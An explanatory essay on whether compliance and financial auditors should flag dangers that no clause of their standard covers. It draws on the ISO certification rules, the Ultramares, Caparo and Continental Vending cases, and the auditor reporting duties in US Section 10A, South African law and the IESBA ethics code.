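# When a compliance auditor should flag harms that no clause of the standard covers

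## What a compliance audit covers and what it leaves out

In a compliance audit, an auditor checks whether an organisation, product or system meets a stated standard. The standard can be a law, a technical norm, a checklist or the terms of a contract. Accountants audit company accounts against financial reporting rules, inspectors audit farms against food-safety checklists, and a newer group of auditors examines artificial intelligence systems and the companies that build them. The organisation being audited is called the auditee, and in most of these fields it also pays the auditor.

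An auditor who spends days inside an organisation sees more than the standard covers, and some of it may be dangerous. An uncovered harm is a danger that no clause of the standard addresses, or that lies outside the part of the organisation the auditor came to examine. An auditor who notices one has to decide whether to flag it, which means telling a manager, the board, the readers of the report, a regulator or the people at risk. The standard gives no guidance on that decision, and the contract usually forbids talking to outsiders. People who evaluate AI models have the same problem, since a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to put on the checklist.

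### Who writes the standard, who sets the scope and who pays

Legislatures write some standards, professional bodies and trade groups write others, and large buyers put their own into supply contracts. Committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, draft many of the technical ones, and ISO's members vote on the drafts. One ISO standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the rules for certifiers, the companies that audit and certify management systems. A management system is the set of policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue an aim such as quality or safety. Standards Malaysia's *Conformity assessment* (2017) reproduces the 2015 text of ISO/IEC 17021-1 with only editorial changes, and Singapore Standards eShop's *Conformity assessment* (2015) records that Singapore confirmed it unchanged in 2024. *Checklist for Document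 Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from the Indian accreditation board NABCB, shows that certifiers of AI management systems also work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, with a supplement called ISO/IEC 42006.

Auditors sometimes help write the rules. On the Malaysian committee that recommended adopting ISO/IEC 17021-1, three of the listed members were departments of one certification company. This is reasonable, since certifiers know the work. But a standard includes a clause about a danger only if someone on a committee thinks of it and the other members agree.

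An audit's scope is the set of sites, units, activities and dates it covers. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier sets the scope after discussing it with the client, but the client first requests a scope in its application. A company can presumably leave a troublesome factory out of its application, but it may not then imply that the certificate applies there.

Standards Malaysia's text lists certifiers' dependence on their clients' fees as a potential threat to impartiality, along with intimidation, such as the threat of being replaced. The safeguards include a rule that the people who did the audit can't decide on the certificate, and a ban on selling the client advice about the system under audit. But the client still pays the certifier, so an auditor who flags a harm the standard doesn't cover puts next year's fee at risk over something outside the job.

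### What an opinion or certificate asserts

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current edition of ISO 19011, defines an audit as a process of obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the auditee fulfils the audit criteria, which are a set of requirements. An audit therefore compares evidence with a list of requirements, and a certificate is a statement that the two matched well enough within the audit's scope and the sample the auditor examined.

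A management-system certificate covers much less than most people would guess. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a client may not suggest that the certificate applies to a product. The auditor must include a disclaimer that the audit relied on sampling, and the client remains responsible for conforming. According to a note in the standard, such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The auditor checks whether the client has a system capable of keeping it within the law, not whether the client is within the law.

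A financial auditor's opinion is similar to a compliance auditor's but broader. It typically states that the accounts as a whole give a true and fair view, so the auditor is less able to defend it by citing compliance with individual clauses.

### Dangers outside the criteria under the ISO rules

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an auditor must record each nonconformity, meaning a failure to fulfil a requirement, against a specific requirement, so the auditor cannot record a danger as a nonconformity if no requirement covers it, however serious it is. The auditor may still record it as an "opportunity for improvement" if the certification scheme allows this, but may not recommend a specific solution. The client must analyse the cause of a nonconformity and correct it, but doesn't have to do either for an opportunity for improvement.

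An auditor can sometimes raise a danger that the standard does not cover. The audit criteria include the client's own documented processes, so the danger may appear in the client's safety manual, which the auditor can then cite. The ban on consultancy does not forbid raising the subject either, because Standards Malaysia's text exempts generic information, including information about management matters that the audited system does not cover.

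A separate rule covers urgent dangers. If evidence suggests "an immediate and significant risk (e.g. safety)", the audit team leader must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier, so that they can decide on appropriate action. The examples of action are changing the audit's plan, objectives or scope, and ending the audit. These all concern the audit itself, and they don't include warning the workforce or calling an inspector.

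ISO 19011 gives guidance for audits generally and is written mainly for organisations that audit themselves or their suppliers. Its recommendations are binding only if a contract or scheme adopts them. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), the draft of the current edition, recommends that auditors tell the auditee without delay about any immediate and significant risk. It also recommends that they note any concern outside the scope and take it to the team leader, "for possible communication to the audit client and auditee". A junior auditor who tells the team leader about a slow leak on a neighbouring site has therefore done everything the draft recommends, even if the leader decides not to tell the client or auditee.

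A certifier may not disclose information about a client to a third party without written consent, unless the certification rulebook or the law requires it. Even then, it must normally tell the client what it has disclosed. The ISO draft has much the same rule. A statutory duty to report, like the one some countries place on financial auditors, would therefore override confidentiality. Without such a duty, the ISO texts give fairly clear guidance on reporting urgent dangers to the client's managers, weaker guidance on slow dangers, and almost none on when to warn outsiders.

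### Four ways a danger can escape the standard

The examples here are invented.

1. The subject is out of scope. A payroll auditor walking through a bakery smells gas near the ovens.
2. The subject is in scope, but the standard has no clause on the danger. A swimming-pool checklist covers chlorine, lifeguards and depth markings, and the auditor sees a drain with enough suction to hold a child under.
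3. The standard has a clause, but its threshold is weak or ambiguous. Warehouse racks must be "adequately secured", and two small screws hold up a four-metre rack.
4. The auditee meets every clause, but the overall picture misleads. A care home employs the required number of nurses, and all of them work the day shift.

The payroll auditor is not a gas engineer and may be wrong about the smell of gas. But nobody will read a payroll certificate as a statement about gas, so staying silent at least creates no false impression. The pool auditor probably does understand pools, but can't tell from the checklist whether its writers overlooked drains or left them to another inspector.

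The auditor has the most power in the warehouse rack case, because somebody has to decide what "adequately" means and the auditor can refuse to pass the rack. The client can answer that two screws satisfy the text, and may find another auditor who agrees. Staying quiet in the care home case seems wrong to me on any view of the auditor's job, because the certificate itself helps to mislead the families who rely on it.

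Real cases often fit more than one of these categories, and the parties argue afterwards about which one applies. If a court decides that an existing clause applied to the danger, then the standard did cover the harm, and the auditor missed it.

### Whom the auditor can tell

An auditor who decides to speak has six steps available, and they run roughly from the most private to the most public.

| Step | Cost in confidentiality | Cost if the alarm is false |
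|---|---|---|
| Tell the client's managers | None | Some staff time and an awkward meeting |
| Tell the board | None outside the organisation | Bad relations with the managers, perhaps a lost contract |
| Write it in the report | Depends on who receives the report | A lasting written mark against the auditee |
| Withdraw from the audit | Small, though outsiders will guess at the reason | The auditee loses its certificate or opinion, and the auditor loses the fee |
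| Tell a regulator | A breach of contract, unless the client consents or the law requires or protects the report | An investigation or a shutdown, and possibly a lawsuit against the auditor |
| Warn the people at risk | The same breach, and nobody can call the information back | Public fear, lost sales and less trust in the next warning |

Withdrawing from the audit protects the auditor's reputation, but it does not inform the people at risk, and the next auditor may not know about the harm either.

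Confidentiality serves the audit as well as the client. Standards Malaysia's text justifies it by the privileged access that auditors need. An auditee that expects leaks will show its auditors less, and they will then notice fewer dangers of any kind. This is a real drawback of reporting a harm to outsiders, although it affects future audits and is hard to measure.

Suppose a false alarm would cause a needless shutdown costing £100,000, while the danger, if real, would do £10 million of harm and only the regulator would act on it. Telling the regulator is then worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is more than about one in a hundred. If the managers would have fixed the problem after a phone call, the same report gains almost nothing and still causes the shutdown. So the case for starting at the top of the table depends on the managers being able and willing to act in time. It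 fails if they are hiding the danger or if the bakery may explode in ten minutes.

### Who can sue an auditor

The client can sue for breach of contract if the auditor did the promised work badly. Anyone else who claims the auditor was negligent must first show that the auditor owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards them. Two rulings, one from New York and one from London, show how hard that is to prove.

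In January 1924 a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., hired the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. to certify its balance sheet. The accountants supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other creditors but not knowing which ones. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. A Stern employee had written $706,843 of fictitious sales beneath the month's total, and a junior accountant had added the figure in, assuming it was correct and leaving verification for later. Ultramares, a finance company, asked for a certified balance sheet, received one of the copies and relied on it to lend Stern money. Stern was bankrupt by January 1925, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for the accountants' negligence.

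In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) wrote for New York's highest court that the evidence supported a finding of negligence, but the court dismissed the negligence claim. EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* quotes the court's reasoning that if a thoughtless slip were enough, accountants would face "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Only the other party to the contract could sue over an honest blunder. The court did order a new trial on the fraud claim. This exception matters for harms the standard doesn't cover, because an auditor who notices a danger and then signs a statement that the danger makes false will struggle to call it an honest blunder.

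In the British case, Caparo bought shares in a company called Fidelity and then took it over, relying on audited accounts. According to E-Law Resources' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman [1990] 2 AC 605 House of Lords*, the accounts showed a pre-tax profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had actually lost over £400,000. Caparo sued the auditors, Touche Ross, and lost in the House of Lords in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990) on the preliminary question of whether they owed it any duty. The judges limited liability for economic loss to cases where the maker of a statement knew who would receive it and for what specific purpose, and the recipient then relied on it. They held that the purpose of a statutory audit was to let shareholders as a body exercise their rights at the general meeting, not to help anyone choose investments, even when a takeover bid was clearly likely.

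Third parties sometimes win claims against auditors. *Liability of auditors* (Huntley and Mirchandani, 1996) cites a 1995 High Court decision, *ADT Ltd. v. BDO Binder Hamlyn*, as proof that *Caparo* will not always protect an auditor. Both rulings concerned financial loss. A person physically injured by a danger that an auditor did not flag brings a different kind of claim, which *Caparo*'s limit on liability for economic loss does not settle. Litigation over breast implants has since tested certifiers' liability to patients.

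The engagement terms, meaning the contract between auditor and client, further narrow the auditor's liability. They define the work and therefore what counts as doing it badly, so a client who bought a payroll audit has little basis for complaining that the auditor missed a gas leak. They may also cap damages, where the law allows, and name the only people entitled to rely on the report. After *Caparo* that last term matters a lot to the auditor, because a duty to outsiders depends heavily on who the auditor knew would read the report, and why.

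All this gives a cautious auditor a reason to keep quiet. A lawyer might well worry that if the auditor comments on one danger outside the scope, it will look as if the auditor has agreed to search for the others.

### The expectation gap

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what the audit delivers. Part of the gap comes from bad work, and better auditing would close it. The accountants in *Ultramares*, for example, missed a crude forgery that ordinary checking would have exposed. The rest of the gap remains even when the auditor does everything right, because people expect things that the standard never required. Harms that no clause covers fall into this second part.

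Certifiers can't blame this entirely on public ignorance. Under the principles in Standards Malaysia's text, certification is valuable to the degree that it establishes public confidence and trust, and the parties with an interest in it include consumers and other members of the public. Yet those people see a certificate or a logo, while the disclaimer about sampling is in a report that goes to the client.

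One response is to explain more prominently how little a certificate means, which is honest but does not reduce the danger. Standard-setters can also add clauses, but they usually need to hear about a danger first, and the person best placed to tell them may be an auditor whose contract forbids it.

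## Accounts that followed the rules and still misled: Continental Vending, 1969

Unlike the auditors in the Stern and Fidelity cases, who were sued for money, the auditors of Continental Vending Machine Corporation faced criminal charges. Their main defence was that accounting rules had not required them to disclose what they knew. In *United States v. Simon*, Friendly (1969), writing for the federal appeals court in New York, upheld their convictions.

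The three men worked for Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery, a large international accounting firm. Carl Simon was the partner in charge of the audit, Robert Kaiser was a junior partner and Melvin Fishman managed the work. They certified Continental's accounts for the year to 30 September 1962. The two sides disputed who knew what and when, so Friendly described the events as the jury could have found them.

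### From Continental to its president

Harold Roth was president of Continental. He also ran Valley Commercial Corporation, a lending business with a single office on Continental's premises, and he owned about a quarter of each company. Money moved between the two companies in both directions.

Continental borrowed from Valley by giving it notes, which are written promises to pay. Valley used the notes as collateral to borrow cash from two banks, then passed the cash to Continental. At the end of the 1962 financial year, Continental owed $1.03 million on these notes.

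Continental also lent to Valley, and Valley lent to Roth, who spent the money on the stock market. Between mid-1957 and January 1963 Valley received over $16 million from Continental and passed over $13 million on to Roth. Valley repaid part of its debt before each year-end and borrowed again afterwards, so the annual accounts showed the debt only when it was low. Valley owed $848,006 at the end of the 1961 financial year and about $2 million three months later. In 1962 the repayments fell far behind, and Valley owed $3.54 million at the year-end and $3.9 million by 15 February 1963, the date of the auditors' certificate.

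Lybrand's staff had noticed the payments to Valley early. In a 1958 memorandum, a previous audit manager wrote that payments had no apparent purpose except to supply Valley with cash, and that later ones had helped Roth buy shares in another company. Fishman read the memorandum at the time. In 1961 Simon warned Roth that Lybrand would have to examine Valley's books if the debt was as large a year later. A year later it was four times as large, and Lybrand certified Continental's accounts without seeing Valley's. When the three certified the 1961 accounts, they had not asked whether Continental's directors knew about the loans, and had instead raised their concern with Roth, who was taking the money.

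### The collateral and Note 2

Roth testified that he told Simon in December 1962 that he could not repay Valley, and that Valley therefore could not repay Continental. The accountants admitted knowing this before they certified. They also agreed that they could not have counted a debt they knew to be uncollectible as an asset of Continental's. Without that asset, Continental's short-term debts would have exceeded its current assets, and its capital would have shrunk by two-thirds.

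Roth and his family therefore pledged their equity in various securities as collateral. This equity was the securities' market value minus what the family had already borrowed against them. About 80% of the securities were Continental's own shares and convertible debentures (bonds that the holder can exchange for shares). The collateral was almost useless as protection because it would lose its value just when Continental most needed it.

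A Lybrand employee checked the amount by listening on an extension while Roth telephoned his banks and brokers. The total came to $2,978,000. Prosecutors argued that other creditors' claims reduced it to $1,978,000, and that the accountants knew or should have known of those claims.

The accountants described all this in Note 2, a footnote to the accounts. The prosecution wrote a version of the note that included what the accountants knew.

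| Subject | Note 2 as published | The prosecution's version |
|---|---|---|
| Where the money went | Roth is an officer, director and stockholder of Valley | Valley lent about the same amount to Roth, who could not repay it |
| Size of the debt | No figure in the note; $3.54 million in the balance sheet | Now $3.9 million |
| Continental's own debt to Valley | Subtracted from what Valley owes | Continental cannot subtract it |
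| Collateral | "Certain marketable securities" worth more than the net debt | Securities worth $2,978,000, about 80% of them Continental's own |

The subtraction was improper because the banks held Continental's notes, so Continental would have to pay the banks whether or not Valley paid Continental. The collateral was more than $900,000 short of the full $3.9 million debt, but it just covered the about $2.87 million that remained after the subtraction.

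While drafting the accounts, Simon asked Roth for about $13,000 still owed for the previous year's audit. Continental's assistant comptroller handed over a cheque and said, "This is going to bounce." Continental mailed its annual report on 20 February. By 25 February the collateral was worth $395,000. On 27 February the government locked up the plant and the American Stock Exchange halted trading in Continental's shares, and the company then went bankrupt.

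### Eight experts and a refused instruction

The defence called eight independent accountants, whom Friendly described as an impressive array of leaders of the profession. They conceded that subtracting the notes was an error, but testified that Note 2 was otherwise consistent with generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules and conventions for American company accounts, and with auditing standards. They said that neither required the defendants to disclose what the collateral consisted of or how much the debt had grown since the year-end. Seven of the eight thought it would have been inappropriate to mention Roth's borrowings.

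They had a serious argument that a balance sheet describes one company's finances, and that what Valley did with its money was Valley's affair as long as collateral covered the debt. If auditors had to disclose such things, people would expect them to trace every loan to an affiliated company in case an officer had pocketed it, which would usually waste time and money. Friendly acknowledged that the prosecution's two accounting witnesses, both from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, were less experienced and less eminent than the defence's.

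The defence asked the trial judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if the accounts as a whole failed, according to GAAP, to present Continental's position fairly, and the accountants had wilfully disregarded accepted standards, knowing that the accounts were false and intending to deceive. This instruction would have made the experts' evidence almost a complete defence. The judge refused and told the jurors to ask whether the accounts "fairly presented" Continental's finances and, if they did not, whether the accountants had acted in good faith. He said that proof of compliance with professional standards was evidence on both points, "very persuasive but not necessarily conclusive".

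Friendly agreed. The experts had not cited any specific rule that permitted or required the omissions. They had relied on the absence of a rule and on the auditor's duty to make an honest judgment, and a jury need not accept an expert's view of whether an honest accountant would have thought a fact important.

Second, GAAP covers the usual case, where nobody has reason to think that managers are dishonest. Friendly accepted that an auditor need not ordinarily investigate what an affiliate does with a loan, or even disclose that some of it went to a shared officer. But an auditor who has reason to suspect looting must investigate. If the suspicion proves right, the auditor must disclose the looting fully, unless the money is safely back and the company has taken steps to prevent a repetition. Friendly wrote that certification "would mean nothing" without such a duty, which he applied at least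 to diversions large enough to threaten the company's solvency.

### The fines and the pardons

The trial judge fined Simon $7,000 and Kaiser and Fishman $5,000 each, and sent nobody to prison. He also said he would have been more lenient than the jury. The accountants' professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), supported them in the appeal court. In its *Brief of American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, Amicus Curiae* (1969), AICPA then urged the Supreme Court to take the case, but the Court declined in March 1970.

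President Nixon pardoned all three unconditionally in December 1972. The Courier-Journal (1973) reported the pardons the following August because their former firm, by then called Coopers & Lybrand, had just audited Nixon's property dealings in California and Florida. The firm's officials denied any connection between the pardons and the audit. The three had resigned more than five years earlier. The managing partner said that they had since built successful careers and that their trial had been decided on "a technical issue". The firm's general counsel said that they never lost their certification as accountants and that the government did not return the fines.

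### Can an auditor break an unwritten rule?

The AICPA was understandably worried that an accountant who followed every published rule, and whose most distinguished colleagues would have done the same, could still be convicted because twelve laypeople later found the result unfair. Those jurors would also know that the company had collapsed. Burton (1975) set out the theory behind this objection in *Fair Presentation*, a lecture given a little over five years after the ruling. Some accountants held that accounts rest on conventions and contain no inherent "truth", so "fairly" can only mean conforming to the agreed norms.

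Burton, the SEC's chief accountant, disagreed. He answered the complaint about lay juries by pointing out that lawyers on both sides spend much of a trial teaching the jury accounting. That helps jurors understand the accounts, but it does less for an accountant who needs to know beforehand what they will decide.

The better answer is that the offence was written down. Federal statutes prohibited knowingly false statements, and the prosecution accepted that it had to prove the accountants knew the accounts were materially false or misleading and deliberately sought to mislead. GAAP was evidence about that offence but did not define it. Several relevant norms were also written down outside GAAP. In its letter accepting the Continental job, Lybrand had promised to extend its procedures if suspicions arose. The firm had also warned staff in a bulletin against the word "secured", because readers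 would take it to mean fully secured. Simon had helped to revise a textbook that included instructions for auditors to scrutinise debts from affiliates.

One of the defence's own experts said that the accountants had to disclose the make-up of the collateral if more than half of it was Continental stock, and another agreed that they had to disclose the growth of the debt if the collateral was insufficient. Together with the conceded error over the notes, this testimony makes Continental a less clear example of accounts that obeyed the rules than its reputation suggests.

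The ruling depends heavily on the auditors' knowledge and intent. Friendly stressed that the court did not have to decide whether auditors commit a crime by closing their eyes to the main issue, Roth's diversion of company money, because Fishman had known about it since 1958. When Continental's lawyer drafted the pledge so that the securities would go to Valley, Kaiser called this "ridiculous" and asked what would stop Roth from taking the money out again as he had before. The holding does not cover an auditor who honestly misjudges a footnote or never finds the looting.

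The limit is looser than it sounds, though, because the jury could infer intent partly from the omissions themselves. Friendly reasoned that naming the collateral would have led readers to ask who owned so much Continental stock, which would have pointed them to Roth. The jury could therefore treat the omission as part of a cover-up, even though most of the experts would have allowed it. The accountants also hurt their case by testifying inconsistently. Simon and Fishman told a bankruptcy official that they had discussed whether to disclose the nature of the collateral and decided against it. At the trial, Simon denied that anyone had considered the question, and Fishman could not recall a discussion.

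None of the auditors stood to profit from the false accounts, and Continental was too small a client to pressure Lybrand. The prosecution argued that they wanted to protect the firm's reputation and hide their own and their predecessors' failure to act in earlier years. If that is right, each year of silence about Roth made the next year's silence more likely, which is a practical reason to flag a danger while it is still small and the auditor is not yet at fault.

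The ruling left two questions open. One is what happens when a specific rule supports the experts' opinion. Friendly rejected their opinion "at least" where no such rule did, and Burton found this wording ambiguous. The other is how far the ruling extends beyond accounting. Financial auditors vouch for the overall picture, so they risk prosecution when accounts meet the clauses but still mislead, as in Continental. An inspector who certifies only that a warehouse met 40 listed requirements makes a much narrower statement, so a prosecutor would have a weaker case under Friendly's reasoning.

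### Fair presentation after *Simon*

Some courts asked for more than Friendly had. Burton quoted a 1974 civil ruling, *Herzfeld v. Laventhol*, in which the judge tested accounts by how they looked to "the untutored eye of an ordinary investor". Burton found this troubling because the same judge also wanted accountants to disclose every fact investors needed, and a full set of facts may baffle an untutored reader. Part of his own test was that accounts should not lead readers to conclusions that the preparers and auditors know to be unlikely or wrong. This is easier to defend as a legal duty because accountants can meet it by acting on what they know, without guessing what a stranger might misunderstand.

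The question arose again in the case of Bernard Ebbers, who as chief executive of the telephone company WorldCom oversaw one of the largest accounting frauds in American history. WorldCom paid other companies to use their lines and had always treated the payments as running costs. Over five quarters in 2001 and 2002, its staff reclassified more than $3.8 billion of them as investment, which raised reported profits. Ebbers appealed against his conviction, arguing that prosecutors should have had to prove a breach of GAAP.

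In *United States v. Ebbers*, Winter (2006) followed *Simon* and rejected the argument. An honest attempt to comply with GAAP can show that a defendant did not intend to deceive. But the rules are "no shield" for someone who misstates a company's finances using methods they know are misleading, even if some of those methods comply. Winter added that GAAP requires accounts as a whole to be fair, so prosecutors who prove that accounts misled have in a sense proved a breach. He also approved an instruction that the jury could treat Ebbers as knowing a fact if he was aware of a high probability that it was true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A rule that punishes only auditors who know about a problem rewards them for not looking, and this instruction removes some of that reward. The court upheld Ebbers's 25-year sentence.

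John Rigas, founder of the cable company Adelphia, and his son Timothy then took the GAAP question to the Supreme Court. Clement, Fisher and Romano urged the justices not to hear the case in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, and the justices declined to hear it.

By then Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to sign two certifications that its financial reports "fairly present" its condition and results in all material respects. The first is limited to what the officers know. An officer who wilfully signs the second knowing it to be false faces up to 20 years in prison. Neither certification mentions GAAP, and when the SEC adopted its rules in August 2002, it explained that the first means more than compliance with GAAP. The auditor's opinion kept the older wording, "present fairly" in conformity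 with GAAP, so managers now vouch for something broader than the auditor does.

Auditors still face claims over accounts that follow the rules. Schulzke recounts in *Wink, Wink, Nudge Judge* that Ernst & Young agreed in 2013 to pay $99 million to investors in Lehman Brothers, the bank that collapsed in 2008. The investors claimed that the firm had used GAAP to mislead them, though the settlement does not establish that they were right. Schulzke wants American courts to take accountants' evidence more seriously, and looks to British company law for help.

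British law includes the exception in the rules. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors may not approve accounts unless they are satisfied that the accounts give a true and fair view. If following the detailed requirements is not enough to give that view, the company must add the missing information. If, in special circumstances, following a requirement would prevent a true and fair view, the directors must depart from it and explain the departure, the reasons for it and its effect in a note. This departure is called the true and fair override. In Burton's day, the AICPA's ethics code already allowed American accountants to depart from official accounting principles that would make accounts misleading, but Burton noted that auditors seldom did so.

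Continental's accountants would not have needed an override, because the experts could name no rule that forbade them to say where the money had gone. The milder British step of adding the missing information would have been enough, and it would have taken about three sentences in Note 2.

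## Financial auditors who find law-breaking: United States and South Africa

Continental's auditors worried for years about the money going to Harold Roth, and they raised their concerns with him. An auditor of an American listed company who did only that today would probably be breaking the law. Since 1996, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act has required auditors who learn of a likely illegal act to make sure that the board's audit committee is informed, and sometimes the SEC as well. South African auditors must write to their own regulator first and tell the client afterwards.

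Both duties cover misconduct that may have little to do with the accounts, such as bribery or illegal dumping. They are financial auditing's closest equivalent to a duty to flag uncovered harms, but they apply only when somebody has broken a law. If a factory poisons a river with an unregulated chemical, neither statute requires its auditor to report it. Accountants call a client's law-breaking "non-compliance with laws and regulations", or NOCLAR.

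### Section 10A, step by step

Congress passed Section 10A in 1995 as part of a law that otherwise mostly made it harder for investors to sue. The section, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, defines an illegal act as an act or omission that violates any law, or any rule with the force of law. The duty starts when the audit firm becomes aware of information indicating that such an act has or may have occurred. It applies even if the firm was not looking for such information and the act does not affect the accounts.

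In a hypothetical case, an auditor checking a paint manufacturer's invoices notices that payments to the waste contractor stopped in March, although the factory kept producing waste solvent. A foreman explains that the solvent now goes into the river at night. The audit firm must then do the following.

1. It decides whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. If so, it considers the possible effect on the accounts, including fines and damages.
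2. As soon as practicable, it informs the appropriate managers and makes sure that the audit committee knows, or the whole board if there is no such committee. It may skip this only if the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. It waits to see what the company does. It must report its conclusions directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts (one large or serious enough to matter to investors), the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit opinion or the auditor's resignation.
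4. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may also resign, but it must still send the report by the same deadline.

If the paint company's board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the SEC should hear from the board by the end of Tuesday or from the auditor by the end of Wednesday. Because of the rule on resignation, the audit firm cannot withdraw and say nothing.

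Nobody can bring a private suit against the firm over a finding, conclusion or statement in the report it sends to the SEC under these rules. This protection does not cover a firm that writes to the SEC early, or about an act that never met the conditions in step 3. The SEC can impose civil penalties on a firm that wilfully fails to report, and on anyone else who caused the failure.

The duty starts very broad and narrows at step 3. Suppose the dumping will probably lead to a $2 million fine. If the paint company earns $3 million a year, the fine is plainly material and the SEC may well hear about it. If the company earns $3 billion, the audit committee will hear about the dumping and the matter will probably end there, even though the river is just as polluted. Accountants do not judge materiality by size alone, and a small sum can matter if it conceals a crime. But they still judge it by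 what matters to investors, so harm to the people downstream counts only if it matters to investors.

Unless a case reaches step 5, confidentiality usually applies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets and enforces the rules for auditors of American listed companies. In its fraud standard for financial years beginning before 15 December 2014, it told auditors that confidentiality would ordinarily prevent them from disclosing possible fraud to anyone beyond senior managers and the audit committee. The exceptions were legal and regulatory requirements, a subpoena, questions from a successor auditor, and the rules for organisations that receive government money.

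### Twenty-nine reports by May 2003

The best public count of Section 10A reports comes from GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), published by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office. The SEC had received 29 reports by 15 May 2003, only six of them before mid-December 1999. Later figures are hard to find, partly because the SEC keeps the reports confidential. PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities* (2025), a brief third-party summary of an SEC notice, still describes the reports as rare.

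SEC officials told GAO that they investigated every report. Of the 29 companies, eight had faced SEC action, ten were under investigation, and the SEC had closed the other 11 cases without formal action. Some of those 11 companies had gone out of business or had hardly any assets. Others had fixed the problem to the SEC's satisfaction, so at least some of the closed cases involved real problems.

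GAO's examples are all accounting matters: improperly recorded revenue, unusual transactions in stock warrants, inadequate disclosures and undisclosed expenses for stock options. GAO lists no bribery, pollution or unsafe products, although the statute covers any violation of law. The list is only a selection, but one would expect this pattern from the materiality test at step 3.

The SEC also looks for reports that auditors should have made. A company that changed its auditor had to file a public notice within five business days that said, among other things, whether the old auditor had stopped relying on management's statements. Companies filed about 2,800 of these notices in the 2002 financial year. Many presumably came from clients of Arthur Andersen, the large audit firm that collapsed that year. SEC staff reviewed all the notices, partly to find cases that should have produced a Section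 10A report.

By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, the first in October 2000. Six had settled, five with suspensions from practising before the SEC for one to ten years and one with monetary penalties. Some of these cases also included more ordinary charges, such as falsely stating that accounts followed GAAP, so we cannot tell from the suspensions what the penalty would have been for failing to report alone.

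### South Africa: the regulator hears first

South Africa's Auditing Profession Act of 2005 uses the term "reportable irregularity". It means an unlawful act or omission by a person responsible for managing the audited organisation, if the act meets any one of these conditions:

- it has caused, or is likely to cause, material financial loss to the organisation or to its partners, members, shareholders, creditors or investors
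- it is fraudulent or amounts to theft
- it is a material breach of a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty of loyalty and care, that the person owes to the organisation or to those same parties.

The South African definition is narrower than the American one because a manager must be responsible for the act. If the paint company's foreman dumps the solvent without any manager's knowledge, the dumping is an illegal act under Section 10A but probably not a reportable irregularity. If the managing director ordered it, the likely fines or the breach of duty to the company could make it reportable. But once an act meets the definition, the auditor has no further test to apply before going to the regulator. A theft need not be large, and the managers' willingness to fix the problem makes no difference at this stage.

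Under section 45, an auditor who is satisfied or has reason to believe that a reportable irregularity has taken place must report it in writing, without delay, to the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA). The auditor then has three days to send the client's management board a copy. Within 30 days of the first report, the auditor must discuss it with the board, give its members a chance to respond and send IRBA a second report. The second report must state that there was no irregularity, that the irregularity has stopped and the client has taken adequate steps to prevent or recover any loss, or that the irregularity is continuing. If it is continuing, IRBA passes the details to the relevant authority, such as the tax service or the pensions regulator.

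In South Africa, an auditor who fails to report commits a crime and faces a fine, up to ten years in prison, or both. Shareholders, creditors and investors may also be able to sue the auditor for the failure. The American statute protects auditors from being sued for reporting.

If an auditor reports before talking to the client, a simple misunderstanding can reach the regulator. But managers who are stealing cannot use the discussion period to talk the auditor out of reporting, or to replace the auditor before anyone outside the company has heard. Honest managers can still explain themselves during the 30 days, when IRBA already has the first report.

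In its newsletter, IRBA (2025) counted 109 first reports and 108 corresponding second reports for January to March 2025. At that rate, there would be about 440 first reports a year, though one quarter may not be typical. The outcomes of the second reports are listed below.

| Auditor's conclusion in the second report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Irregularity continuing | 75 | 69% |
| No longer continuing | 27 | 25% |
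| No irregularity existed | 6 | 6% |

The most common continuing breaches were of company law, income tax and tax administration law, and the laws on pension funds and unemployment insurance. Several others were of value-added tax or higher education law, and the rest included breaches of labour law, anti-corruption law and the rules for apartment buildings and trusts. The range is wider than GAO found in the American reports, but much of it concerns money and paperwork. IRBA names no environmental or safety law, though its list of examples is incomplete.

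### Permission to report: the IESBA code

An auditor in a country without such a statute has to rely on professional ethics. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code that many national bodies adopt in whole or in part. Its rules on non-compliance with laws and regulations (NOCLAR), in force since July 2017, permit an auditor to disclose law-breaking to an appropriate authority without the client's consent, even where no law requires disclosure. Disclosing in good faith under these rules does not breach the code's duty of confidentiality.

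The auditor must first raise the matter with management and, where appropriate, the board, and advise them to stop the breach, repair the damage or report the breach themselves. If their response is inadequate, the auditor decides whether the public interest calls for further action. The test is whether a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditor had acted appropriately. Further action can mean going to an authority, resigning or both, but resigning does not replace other steps the situation demands. In exceptional circumstances, an auditor who believes a breach is imminent and would cause substantial harm may go to the authority immediately.

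The code covers harm to employees and the general public, and the harm need not be financial. Its examples of relevant law include environmental protection and public health. It is therefore the only one of the three sets of rules under which harm to the paint company's neighbours is itself a reason to report. It still requires a breach of law and excludes personal misconduct unrelated to the client's business.

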